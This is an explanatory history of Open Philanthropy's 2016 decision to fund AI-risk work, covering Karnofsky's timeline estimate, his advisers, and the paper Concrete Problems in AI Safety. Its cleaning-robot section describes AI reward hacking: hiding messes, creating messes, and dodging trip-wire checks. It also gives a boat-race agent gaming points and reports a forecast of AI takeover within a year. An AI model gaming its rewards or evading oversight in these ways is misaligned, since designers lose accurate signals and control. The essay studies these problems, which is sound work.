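Karnofsky's argument from recent progress depended on whether intelligence needs many algorithms or only a few. He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. If every function needs its own algorithm, researchers have a very long list of algorithms to invent, but if a few algorithms serve many functions, one breakthrough can bring progress on many tasks at once. He thought existing knowledge of AI and the brain was compatible with both views.

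Advances in image recognition, speech recognition and Go gave some support to the idea that a few methods would be enough, because deep learning had contributed to all of them. In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. On one speech recognition test, errors fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

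In footnotes included in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) noted that the image programs generally did badly on pictures very different from ImageNet photographs. It was therefore wrong to say that they matched people at recognising images in general. DeepMind trained a separate copy of its Atari system on each game, so the system did not show that one program could master many games, although it seemed to.

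Dewey compiled the list of results, choosing those that the technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers. One result, Baidu's speech system Deep Speech 2, was partly Amodei's own work. The results were public and other researchers could check them, but Karnofsky got his sense of how much they mattered from the advisers.

He concluded that there was "a live possibility" of reaching transformative AI by exploring deep learning further, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality. To estimate how likely this was, he needed someone to judge what was still missing.

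### The core open problems document

Over several months before the post, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt worked on a document about "core open problems" in AI. These were seemingly important kinds of reasoning that people could do but researchers had not managed to reproduce. The three also discussed research that might lead to progress on each problem. Amodei and Olah were then at Google Brain.

Open Philanthropy held a meeting at its offices to get wider input, with three more early-career researchers from universities and companies. All six then continued to work on the document. Karnofsky did not describe any individual's views, but he drew these conclusions from the work:

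- The number of core problems was not clearly large, and many of them might have overlapping solutions.
- Extending and improving deep learning might solve many of them.
- No problem clearly required a large number of breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further direct study of the brain.
- Progress on a fairly small number of problems could let AI match or exceed people in a large number of domains.
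- The participants' combined estimates pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

So Karnofsky's figure was the same as the participants'. He did not describe calculating a probability from the list of problems. The participants had studied the problems, judged how hard they were, and estimated a probability from that judgment. Karnofsky said that a longer and more varied list, or lower estimates from the advisers, could have led him to a much lower probability.

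This was more careful than an off-the-cuff survey answer, because the researchers had discussed the question in detail for months. But those discussions also meant that their six estimates were not independent. Six is also a very small group, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his three main advisers were relatively junior and did not represent the field.

A larger problem is that much of the argument depended on the participants not finding an obstacle. Karnofsky contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where people could point to several difficult steps, some of them slow because of long experiments and regulation. Failing to find such steps in AI is good evidence only if the participants would probably have found any that existed. Karnofsky thought it "highly possible" that they had missed many core problems. Early AI researchers had made this mistake. According to a history that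 Muehlhauser quoted, most of them thought that not knowing how humans think was a minor problem they would overcome in a few years.

The researchers of 2016 had better grounds for confidence because they had a general method that was already working. But they still had to estimate a number of years from a list of missing abilities. Muehlhauser had seen people use such lists for the opposite purpose, to argue that human-level AI must be at least 15 or 20 years away, and he had not seen any of them rely on much more than gut feeling.

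One obstacle that Karnofsky did mention was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. He wrote that it might turn out to be very difficult and cause a dramatic slowdown, but that nobody should confidently expect this. The group was right on this point, since training on huge amounts of unlabelled text became the basis of large language models in the following years.

Karnofsky hoped the researchers would publish the document but left the choice to them, and they apparently never did. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a guide to its main writings on AI, which lists the 2016 post and later reports on timing but not the document. The document is easy to confuse with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which also had six authors, including Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, but that paper is about preventing accidents, not about when advanced AI will arrive. Karnofsky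 didn't name the other three people who worked on the unpublished document, so it is unclear whether the same six wrote both.

### Pascal's Mugging again

In 2012 Karnofsky had objected to funding work on AI risk because its supporters multiplied enormous stakes by probabilities that nobody could estimate. In 2016 he was relying on enormous stakes and an uncertain probability himself. He still held that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high, but he argued that his estimate was different because it came from a real investigation.

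His best argument was that the investigation could have gone against him. The advisers might have found more problems or given lower odds. The surveys might have produced much later dates, and the hardware comparisons might have shown that computers were still decades behind the brain, but none of this happened.

He also argued that 10% was large enough for him to distinguish from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave a chance of 5% or less to stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. He thought it would take at least six to 12 months of further work or new information to bring his estimate below 10%. This shows how much effort he had put into the estimate, but not that it was correct.

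Elsewhere in the post he came close to the reasoning he rejected, writing that a figure below 10% "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time". The lack of a good argument for 5% does not by itself make 10% correct. His position differed from the one he had criticised because he also had positive evidence, most of it from the advisers.

The defence also addressed only part of Karnofsky's old objection, because the 10% estimate covered the arrival of transformative AI and not the chance that a grant would make it safer. To address the rest, he relied on his separate argument that useful work was possible.

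Karnofsky thought an interested reader could repeat his search for surveys and trends, and that experts would mostly accept his view that AI might need either many insights or only a few. But he acknowledged that those points did not justify the estimate by themselves. To accept the rest of his case, a reader had to believe that the advisers were strong researchers who thought carefully, knew what was happening across the field, and reported other people's views accurately. Karnofsky believed this because he had spent a great deal of time with them. He could think of no way for a reader to reach the same view except by forming similar relationships or becoming an expert.

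Open Philanthropy could have made the estimate easier to check by publishing the list of problems, even without names, or each participant's probability. Other researchers might then have pointed out what was missing. The 2016 ranking depended most on the judgment of a few people Karnofsky trusted. He chose not to use the definition in *Superintelligence* and did not put much trust in the number from Bostrom's survey with Müller.

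### How has the estimate fared?

Karnofsky had planned more work on timing, including a study of how well past long-term forecasts had done. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much from such forecasts, partly because many were too vague to judge.

Meanwhile, some people close to Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI quite soon. They described this years later in replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), which accused the funder of having expected AI much too late. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading figure in effective altruism, recalled that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to the funder's staff, expected it within 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord had collected forecasts that year at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where he worked. The eight median dates for artificial general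 intelligence ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. As a group, these forecasters thought there was about an even chance of advanced AI in the period for which Karnofsky had publicly claimed at least 10%.

Open Philanthropy's best-known later study, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), pointed to a later date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder, gave a median date of 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022. She compared the computation needed to train a transformative system with the amount somebody could afford. She based the amount needed on several biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime or the computation evolution did in producing it. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement over time while computing became cheaper and budgets grew. Her colleague Tom Davidson wrote two other reports, one of which implied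 significantly later dates than Cotra's and the other significantly earlier ones, according to a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*.

Karnofsky gave a fuller forecast in 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If the 10% is taken as exact, keeping it for 2036 was a slight increase, because a 10% chance over 20 years, spread evenly, falls to about 7.6% for the 15 years left after the first five. By December 2025 his estimate was above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", according to an unsigned copy of a reply to Yudkowsky that is evidently his.

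Forecasts became much more urgent in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2016, expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also noted that there were many sceptics.

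Whether transformative AI arrives by 2036 could still depend on the definition. Cotra had quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, to 20–30% a year, which would double the world economy in three or four years. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2025 debate, still gave 2045 as his median date by this standard. Karnofsky's 2016 definition is easier to meet, because AI able to do most jobs at human cost would count even before the economy had grown much.

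More than ten of Karnofsky's 20 years have now passed, and his 10% minimum looks much too low as a forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, a forecast of exactly 10% will score 0.81, compared with 0.98 for 1% and 0.25 for 50%. The advisers were right that a few general methods might achieve a great deal, but the number Karnofsky took from them gave readers little idea of how soon that could happen.

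## Did the paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety influence the decision?

The published paper came too late to influence the announcement of 6 May 2016. Olah presented it for Google on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), and Karnofsky added the link to his May post two days later. The paper's reference list includes two web pages consulted on 13 June, so the authors were still working on the text then.

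The paper's ideas could have reached Karnofsky well before it was published. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thanked him, Beckstead and Dewey for "helpful discussions and comments". This shows that the funder's staff knew about the work before publication, but the acknowledgement gives no dates, so they may not have known about it before the decision. It also doesn't show who influenced whom. To find out whether the ideas came before the announcement, we need to compare what the paper covers with what Karnofsky had already written in May.

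### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, not misuse. Designers normally give a machine learning system an objective, a formal rule that scores what it does. Accidents can happen when designers choose the wrong objective, when they know the right one but cannot check it often enough, or when the objective is fine but the system has not yet learned enough to avoid doing harm. The paper divides these failures into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

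Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves out things the designers care about. Suppose the designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will break it if that is even slightly faster. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything worth protecting.

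A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the robot's surroundings, but this is hard to define. If the robot has to keep the room as it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is carrying something heavy. They could also limit the robot's influence, using a measure of how precisely its actions control the future. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as just one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

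In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If the designers notice that cleaner offices use more bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Capping the total reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, since it would still get the full reward the designers intended. Concrete Problems in AI Safety suggests "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that alert the designers when a system exploits them, but a capable enough system might recognise these and cheat elsewhere.

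The third problem is scalable oversight. A person could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody will do that after every job. The robot has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and occasionally from a careful inspection. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones without asking about every object.

Safe exploration matters because a robot has to try new methods to improve, and some experiments are disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Designers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't foresee every disaster for a system that runs a power grid. They could let such a system practise in a simulation, or experiment only where someone could still reverse the damage.

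The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office. It might also be confident in that choice and so give no warning. One partial remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If Indian speakers supply 5% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser but make up half of its users, each of their recordings should get 0.50/0.05 = 10 times its original weight. This only works if the link between sounds and words is the same in both settings, which the designers can't confirm without labelled recordings from the new one. The result also becomes unreliable when it depends heavily on a few examples.

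### What the May post had already listed

Karnofsky had already mentioned most of these problems in May, in a single long sentence about technical challenges. Four of the five have a fairly close counterpart there:

| Problem in the June paper | Nearest item in the May post |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Systems that avoid unreasonably far-reaching impacts |
| Reward hacking | Systems that don't seize control of their rewards or exploit gaps between the reward and what the designers meant |
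| Scalable oversight | Challenges related to Christiano's approach |
| Safe exploration | None |
| Distributional shift | Machine learning that can cope with large changes in its inputs, or at least detect them |

Karnofsky's list was also broader, including theoretical work on how powerful AI ought to behave. It also included transparency, which Amodei and colleagues mentioned only as a related problem. They thought mathematical proof was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

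The two texts are closest on reward tampering, Karnofsky's main example. The paper's example is a system that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Like Karnofsky, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces the problem partly to goals that a system can observe only indirectly, and suggests that only a quite sophisticated system might be dangerous in this way.

Still, Karnofsky's writing and the paper may agree because both drew on the same earlier work. Concrete Problems in AI Safety cites earlier work on both side effects and reward tampering, including a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong on limiting an AI's impact. Two of the papers it cites on reward tampering were by Dewey, who could have given Karnofsky the sensor example independently of the paper.

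### Authors who were also advisers

A better explanation for most of the overlap is that the same people contributed to both texts. On the day Google presented the paper, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in a short post, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that four of the paper's authors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. The other two were John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

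At least two of the four, Amodei and Steinhardt, had been advising Open Philanthropy on research topics long before May 2016. They supplied the topics it highlighted in its August 2015 background study. Steinhardt already had the title of science adviser that month, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015). In the May post, Karnofsky reported that his team had spent part of the previous two months working with several technical advisers to identify "the most important concrete, known technical challenges".

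Karnofsky did not name the advisers who did this work or say whether he had seen a draft of the paper. The May list and the paper probably came out of the same discussions, but this is an inference. Both use the word "concrete", which is too common to prove a connection.

Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, raised one idea that later appeared in both texts. In the August 2015 conversation, he explained that computer scientists could prove only simple "contracts" about software, such as that a number stays within a certain range. He thought researchers had neglected the question of how to state more complicated contracts about the real world. Karnofsky included formal specification in his list in May 2016. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued for machine learning systems with clear contracts, because most existing ones were reliable only if new data resembled the training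 data. The paper cited other researchers for this view, so it was not Steinhardt's alone, but he had raised it with Open Philanthropy ten months before the paper came out.

Open Philanthropy may also have helped to produce the paper. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, which Open Philanthropy had co-funded with Musk, supported Christiano's work on it. He might well have received the grant without Open Philanthropy's share, but that money went into the research before the paper could influence Open Philanthropy.

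The paper gives the decision less independent support than it might seem to, because much of its agreement with the May post came from the same people, Karnofsky's advisers. Someone who found nearly the same problems in the post and in a paper from Google might have thought that two separate groups had reached the same conclusion. Karnofsky had worried in May that his closest advisers might be reinforcing the funder's views, and the paper could not resolve this concern.

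Support for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" extended beyond Open Philanthropy's advisers. Schulman and Mané co-wrote it, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, gave detailed feedback. The Google Brain team encouraged the authors to publish it. Karnofsky had found this kind of expert support lacking in 2012, but people could support the paper without accepting MIRI's conclusions.

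### Christiano's blog posts came first

Christiano's essays are more likely than the paper to have influenced the decision. He had been publishing them on a blog called AI Control, which the paper dates to 2015, and Karnofsky cited them in the May post. Concrete Problems in AI Safety also says that its discussion of scalable oversight "draws heavily" on an informal essay from that blog. Christiano's blog is the only documented written source for both the post and the paper.

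According to a profile by the Future of Life Institute, Christiano wanted people to be able to measure how well a machine was doing what they wanted, even once it was more intelligent than they were. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a simplified version of this problem. In this setup, the system receives its true reward in only a small share of training rounds, although its final result depends on all of them. So it has to learn which more readily available signals predict the reward, and when they are reliable.

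In a simple test, a system playing an Atari game learns its real score only occasionally but can always see the score on the screen, so it should learn to use the display. Researchers can then let it change the displayed score without changing the real one, and see which it pursues. Similarly, if the cleaning robot's reward depends on occasional thorough inspections, it gains nothing by hiding dirt under a rug, because that only makes the owner's first impression less reliable. Concrete Problems in AI Safety suggested starting with very simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and revealing the reward in a random 10% of rounds to see whether the system still learned almost as well as when it always saw the reward.

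Christiano's posts appeared before the decision, and Karnofsky, who made it, named them. But he put them at the end of a list of challenges and did not write that they had changed his mind, which he credited to conversations. He could also have learned the ideas in person from Christiano, who was an adviser. The posts probably helped persuade him that there was useful technical work to do, but their own effect seems small.

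Christiano's ideas may have mattered more to what Open Philanthropy supported later. In a 2017 talk, Dewey said he was "really optimistic" about one of them, "act-based agents", as a new direction for research.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* names Steinhardt's June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, as another inspiration. In the introduction, Steinhardt hoped that other AI researchers would set out their own views on the risks. One section of the essay was called "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research", which is also a fair description of the paper's strategy.

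### Why the authors wrote it

Amodei explained his reasons in two interviews. In the earlier one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he began with his own work on speech recognition. A system trained on American speakers in quiet surroundings performed terribly with other accents or background noise. Then, while he was at Google, a photo system labelled black people as gorillas. He looked for research on such failures and found it scattered across unrelated parts of the literature, much of it tied to particular applications.

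He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that people were already building or would build within a few years. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the scattered technical work and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's thinking about the far future.

A year later, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had found the existing discussion of AI safety too abstract to act on. He also thought machine learning researchers were confused about the subject. Many believed it was about machines rising up against their creators, or worried that any talk of safety would encourage that fear. He wanted to give them problems they could test.

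Neither explanation mentions Open Philanthropy. Both are retrospective, and a scientist may prefer to give scientific reasons for a paper. But they are specific and fit his earlier career, so there is no good reason to think "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written to justify the funder's decision.

The paper's approach suited Karnofsky's plan to bring mainstream researchers into the field, but it left out his main reason for making AI a priority. He cared most about global catastrophes from transformative AI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking such extreme scenarios, and it called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

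Amodei himself took the extreme scenarios seriously. He told Wiblin that he could see no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI could not destroy humanity. But he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, and guessed there might be a better than even chance that the way to make advanced AI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

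"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" showed that researchers could define some safety problems and run experiments on them in 2016, but not that the experiments would lead to solutions. It described its ideas about wrong objectives as preliminary and said that fully solving reward hacking would be very difficult. It also could not show that solutions for weak systems would work for powerful ones. Amodei told Wiblin that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, and he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance. Karnofsky needed some of the work to carry over to powerful systems, and the paper gave him a plausible reason to expect this, since a wrong objective can cause trouble at any level of ability.

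### What happened after publication

Open Philanthropy used the paper immediately. In his June post, Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge whether work on AI risk was tractable. In May he had written that the details of the technical challenges were beyond the scope of his post, so the paper gave readers something they could check for themselves. He also recommended it as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy "would be most excited to fund". Possible applicants could learn from this what the funder wanted, and this use of the paper is its clearest documented effect on Open Philanthropy.

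By 2017, Dewey's two priorities for technical research were reward learning, in which a system learns what people want by interacting with them, and reliability in unfamiliar situations. They match the way Amodei divided the paper's problems when he spoke to Wiblin that summer, into failures that come from a wrong objective and failures that happen despite a right one. But Dewey said the priorities came from conversations with MIRI, Bostrom's institute, academics, and the funder's advisers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of those advisers had helped write the paper, so it is again hard to separate the paper's influence from theirs.

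Dewey also reported that it had been easier than expected to find common ground with AI researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably helped because it described the problems in terms researchers already used, but the prospect of a grant presumably helped too.

Some of the early praise came from people already involved. Krakovna (2016), whom the authors had thanked for detailed feedback, called the paper "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. Opinion was more divided at OpenAI, where Amodei had moved by the time of the interviews. He told Wiblin that many colleagues cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could work on it yet. The paper and its follow-up convinced some of them. Others thought the work was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see its connection with advanced AI, and Amodei admitted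 they might turn out to be right.

In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind followed up with a project that addressed reward hacking and scalable oversight. Their system first acts at random and shows a person two video clips of its behaviour, and the person picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict what the person would reward, and the system tries to score well by that prediction. It then shows new clips, and the person corrects it again. Nobody has to write down the objective in advance. Developers later used much the same method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

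Amodei also had a real example of reward hacking by then. In a boat-racing game, the player earned points for hitting targets along the course. A system that learned to maximise points circled in a small lagoon full of targets without finishing the race.

Other researchers turned the problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented small artificial worlds in which a system could cause side effects, game its reward or explore dangerously. Two learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted, because they had no way to detect the difference. *Concrete Problems* was one of several influences on this work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cited Amodei and colleagues for the problem of side effects, but a 2014 work for safe exploration and a 2009 one for distributional shift.

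*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for making AI systems follow their users' intentions, listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among several earlier attempts to organise the field. By 2021 *Concrete Problems* had become a standard reference, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called it a "landmark paper".

In 2021 Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped to write a replacement. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argued that recent large models had created new safety problems, and proposed four areas of research: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and reducing the hazards of deployment. The 2016 list had been a starting point, as its authors intended, and researchers still found it useful for explaining the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*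 (2024) introduced AI safety with the 2016 paper's example of a cleaning robot.

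## How much did friends, housemates and advisers matter?

Friends and advisers mattered a great deal to the 2016 decision, mainly because they gave Karnofsky evidence that he could not easily get or judge by himself. In his companion post on timing, he called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt "close friends" whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He saw a risk in relying on them but did not think he should discard what he had learned from them just because they were his friends.

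It is harder to tell whether friendship also made him easier to persuade, partly because the public record of personal ties is incomplete. Open Philanthropy used to disclose such ties when it published a grant. In August 2017 it generally stopped doing so and removed most of the old disclosures. *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff also edited *Hits-Based Giving* to fit the new practice.

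### Who knew whom

These are the main ties that Karnofsky and his colleagues left on record:

| Person | Tie to Karnofsky | Tie to AI or the people worried about it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Close friend and adviser; by March 2017 also a housemate and the brother of his fiancée | Researcher at Baidu, Google Brain and then OpenAI |
| Chris Olah | Close friend and adviser | Researcher at Google Brain |
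| Jacob Steinhardt | Close friend and adviser | Doctoral student at Stanford |
| Paul Christiano | Friend and adviser; by March 2017 also a housemate | Worked on MIRI's mathematics, later at OpenAI |
| Nick Beckstead | Housemate and colleague | Formerly at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Carl Shulman | Acquaintance since 2007 | Formerly at MIRI |
| Daniel Dewey | Colleague | Formerly at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute; had been a MIRI research associate |
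| Luke Muehlhauser | Colleague | Formerly MIRI's executive director |

Karnofsky's advisers mostly worked in mainstream AI research, but his colleagues Beckstead, Dewey and Muehlhauser had all worked for MIRI or Bostrom's institute, where people already worried about AI. In the May announcement, Karnofsky presented Dewey's background as an advantage, because he wanted his team to know the people who had thought hardest about the risks. That shared background also made the team less likely to include someone who thought the whole subject was a mistake.

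### The 2013 meeting with MIRI

These contacts became closer in 2013, when Karnofsky moved to San Francisco. That September his colleagues consulted Shulman about how likely global catastrophes were and how much future generations matter morally (GiveWell, 2013). On 27 October, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

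Karnofsky had called the meeting. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he explained at the start that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's "bad strategy", although he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

A summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval lists 12 disagreements, all between Yudkowsky and one or more of the three visitors. The visitors never oppose each other. So Karnofsky's friends shared many of his doubts and were not trying to convert him to MIRI's views.

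Yudkowsky described an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. They also thought that a system that only answers questions was fairly plausible, and that people could inspect its inner workings without too much trouble. Less than three years later, both men had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view, though not to his conclusions. They co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats milder cases of a badly chosen objective as a serious research problem.

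Amodei asked whether an AI would be unsafe if it contained parts that nobody fully understood. He imagined that in 10 or 20 years Google would use statistical methods to build a vision system as good as the human brain's. Yudkowsky said he would mostly be happy to use such a part for perception. He was more nervous about letting similar methods control how a system rewrote itself, because one error there could permanently change its goals.

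Yudkowsky also said he did not trust testing, because a system that works 10,000 times in simulation will face different conditions when it is first used in the real world. He called this the problem of "context changes". In May 2016 Karnofsky used nearly the same phrase, "major context changes", in his list of ways an accident could happen. He may have picked it up elsewhere, since machine learning researchers had long studied the same problem. But he had heard the argument from Yudkowsky two and a half years earlier, and MIRI's thinking may have influenced the May post through conversation more than his citations suggest.

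The visitors already held some of the views behind the later grantmaking plan. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Karnofsky believed academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose causes by how much good they would do, and that many would do good research on AI safety if somebody could get them to work on it. Amodei and Steinhardt thought describing a problem in ordinary English was enough to interest academics in it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before it could hand over the rest.

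Steinhardt discussed the subject again with Muehlhauser the following January, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised. He thought differences in culture and communication might be MIRI's main obstacle to reaching other researchers. To present AI safety to them, he would start with the harm that badly engineered systems do, then point out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. So Karnofsky's friends were discussing the idea of presenting AI safety as a problem for mainstream engineers before *Superintelligence* appeared.

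### What he learned in January 2014

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014, this time without his advisers. In his memoir he linked to this conversation as one that had changed his view of how people at MIRI argued. He had come to see that they seldom relied on arguments like Pascal's Mugging.

MIRI's staff had told Karnofsky as much in 2011, so it can't have been entirely new to him. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) suggests what else he may have learned. In it, he complained that people kept telling him to read "Astronomical Waste", although the essay doesn't ask whether work on existential risk is neglected. Yudkowsky endorsed the objection and suggested a joint statement. He agreed that if existential risk were getting enough money, the next donation should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity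 GiveWell had recommended. Muehlhauser said that neglectedness was a major part of his own reasons, but Yudkowsky didn't think it was enough to make the case.

Karnofsky had been arguing about this for years, mostly with MIRI's readers. In an email exchange that MIRI (2014) published in edited form, he reconstructed how the argument had felt in about 2009. A composite Less Wrong reader tells him that GiveWell's recommendations are interesting but that future people have value, and Karnofsky replies, bewildered, that he thinks so too. He had been judging MIRI partly by its supporters, but when he spoke with its leaders in person, he found that they accepted one of his own criteria for choosing causes.

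They also agreed that the worldview with the biggest numbers should not automatically win. Suppose a donor is 99% sure a gift will save ten lives, but sees a 1% chance that it will save a billion. Simple multiplication gives an expected value of about 10 million lives, nearly all of it from the view the donor thinks is almost certainly wrong. Karnofsky preferred to give competing views closer to equal weight. Yudkowsky doubted anybody could justify this rigorously, but he mentioned Bostrom's related idea of a parliament where delegates for different views negotiate, with influence in proportion to each view's credibility.

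Disagreements remained. Karnofsky thought that people who simply did good things had a better record than people who planned for the distant future. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that faster economic growth might be harmful, because work on AI capabilities is easier to divide among many teams than work on safety is. They were much less sure of this than of their main claims about AI.

Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI risk. Karnofsky said the amount was less than Good Ventures had, and that "we're probably going to do something." He also thought that existential risks as a whole did not have nearly enough funding, but he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that they did not "see eye to eye on AI". Karnofsky was therefore already interested in catastrophic risks, but not yet persuaded about AI, in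 the month his team began to investigate it, about half a year before Bostrom's book came out.

### From curiosity to peer group

Karnofsky changed his mind about the effective altruism community as well as about AI. He had found its early members interesting but unimpressive. They had achieved little he could point to, some seemed hard to work with, and they drew startling conclusions from short arguments with little investigation. They often told him he was rejecting their ideas only because they sounded absurd. In the memoir he conceded that this might have been a factor, "even a major one", though he had tried to guard against it.

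By 2016 he saw the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. The change was partly in the community itself, which had become more interested in altruism. Less Wrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity in 2010. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours became full-time organisations in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" became common in 2013.

Karnofsky also got to know more of the people, partly through visits to the UK in 2014 and 2015. He singled out Shulman, who he thought knew a great deal and read the literature as critically as GiveWell did. He found that key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute generally expected to argue that their main scenarios had a probability of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%", the same two thresholds he had used for his own timing estimate that May. He may have been describing their views in his own terms, but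 by then they were all making very similar kinds of argument.

He gave two further reasons, both weaker than they look. One was that his team had investigated several causes popular in the community, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare, and rated them highly. This was not an independent check, because many of his staff belonged to the community. But the team also chose causes such as criminal justice reform and land use, so it was not simply copying the community's priorities.

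The other reason was AI risk, which he now regarded as a case of "genuine early insight". But he also wrote that his growing respect for the community had made him more inclined to believe its arguments about AI, so each view supported the other.

He no longer thought he should try to become more like conventionally successful people. He found that they were often too busy to think carefully about these topics, and that good habits from other work could not make up for that. This reasoning is sensible when applied to any one busy person, but it also gave him a standing reason to prefer his friends' views to those of more accomplished outsiders.

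### Was his social circle a minor factor?

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether he had changed his mind because the people around him had changed. He answered in the memoir for Open Philanthropy that his social circle was a factor, but "a relatively minor one". He lived with Beckstead and had heard more of other people's views through him. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved. Outside the house, he had little social contact with the community but a fair amount of professional contact.

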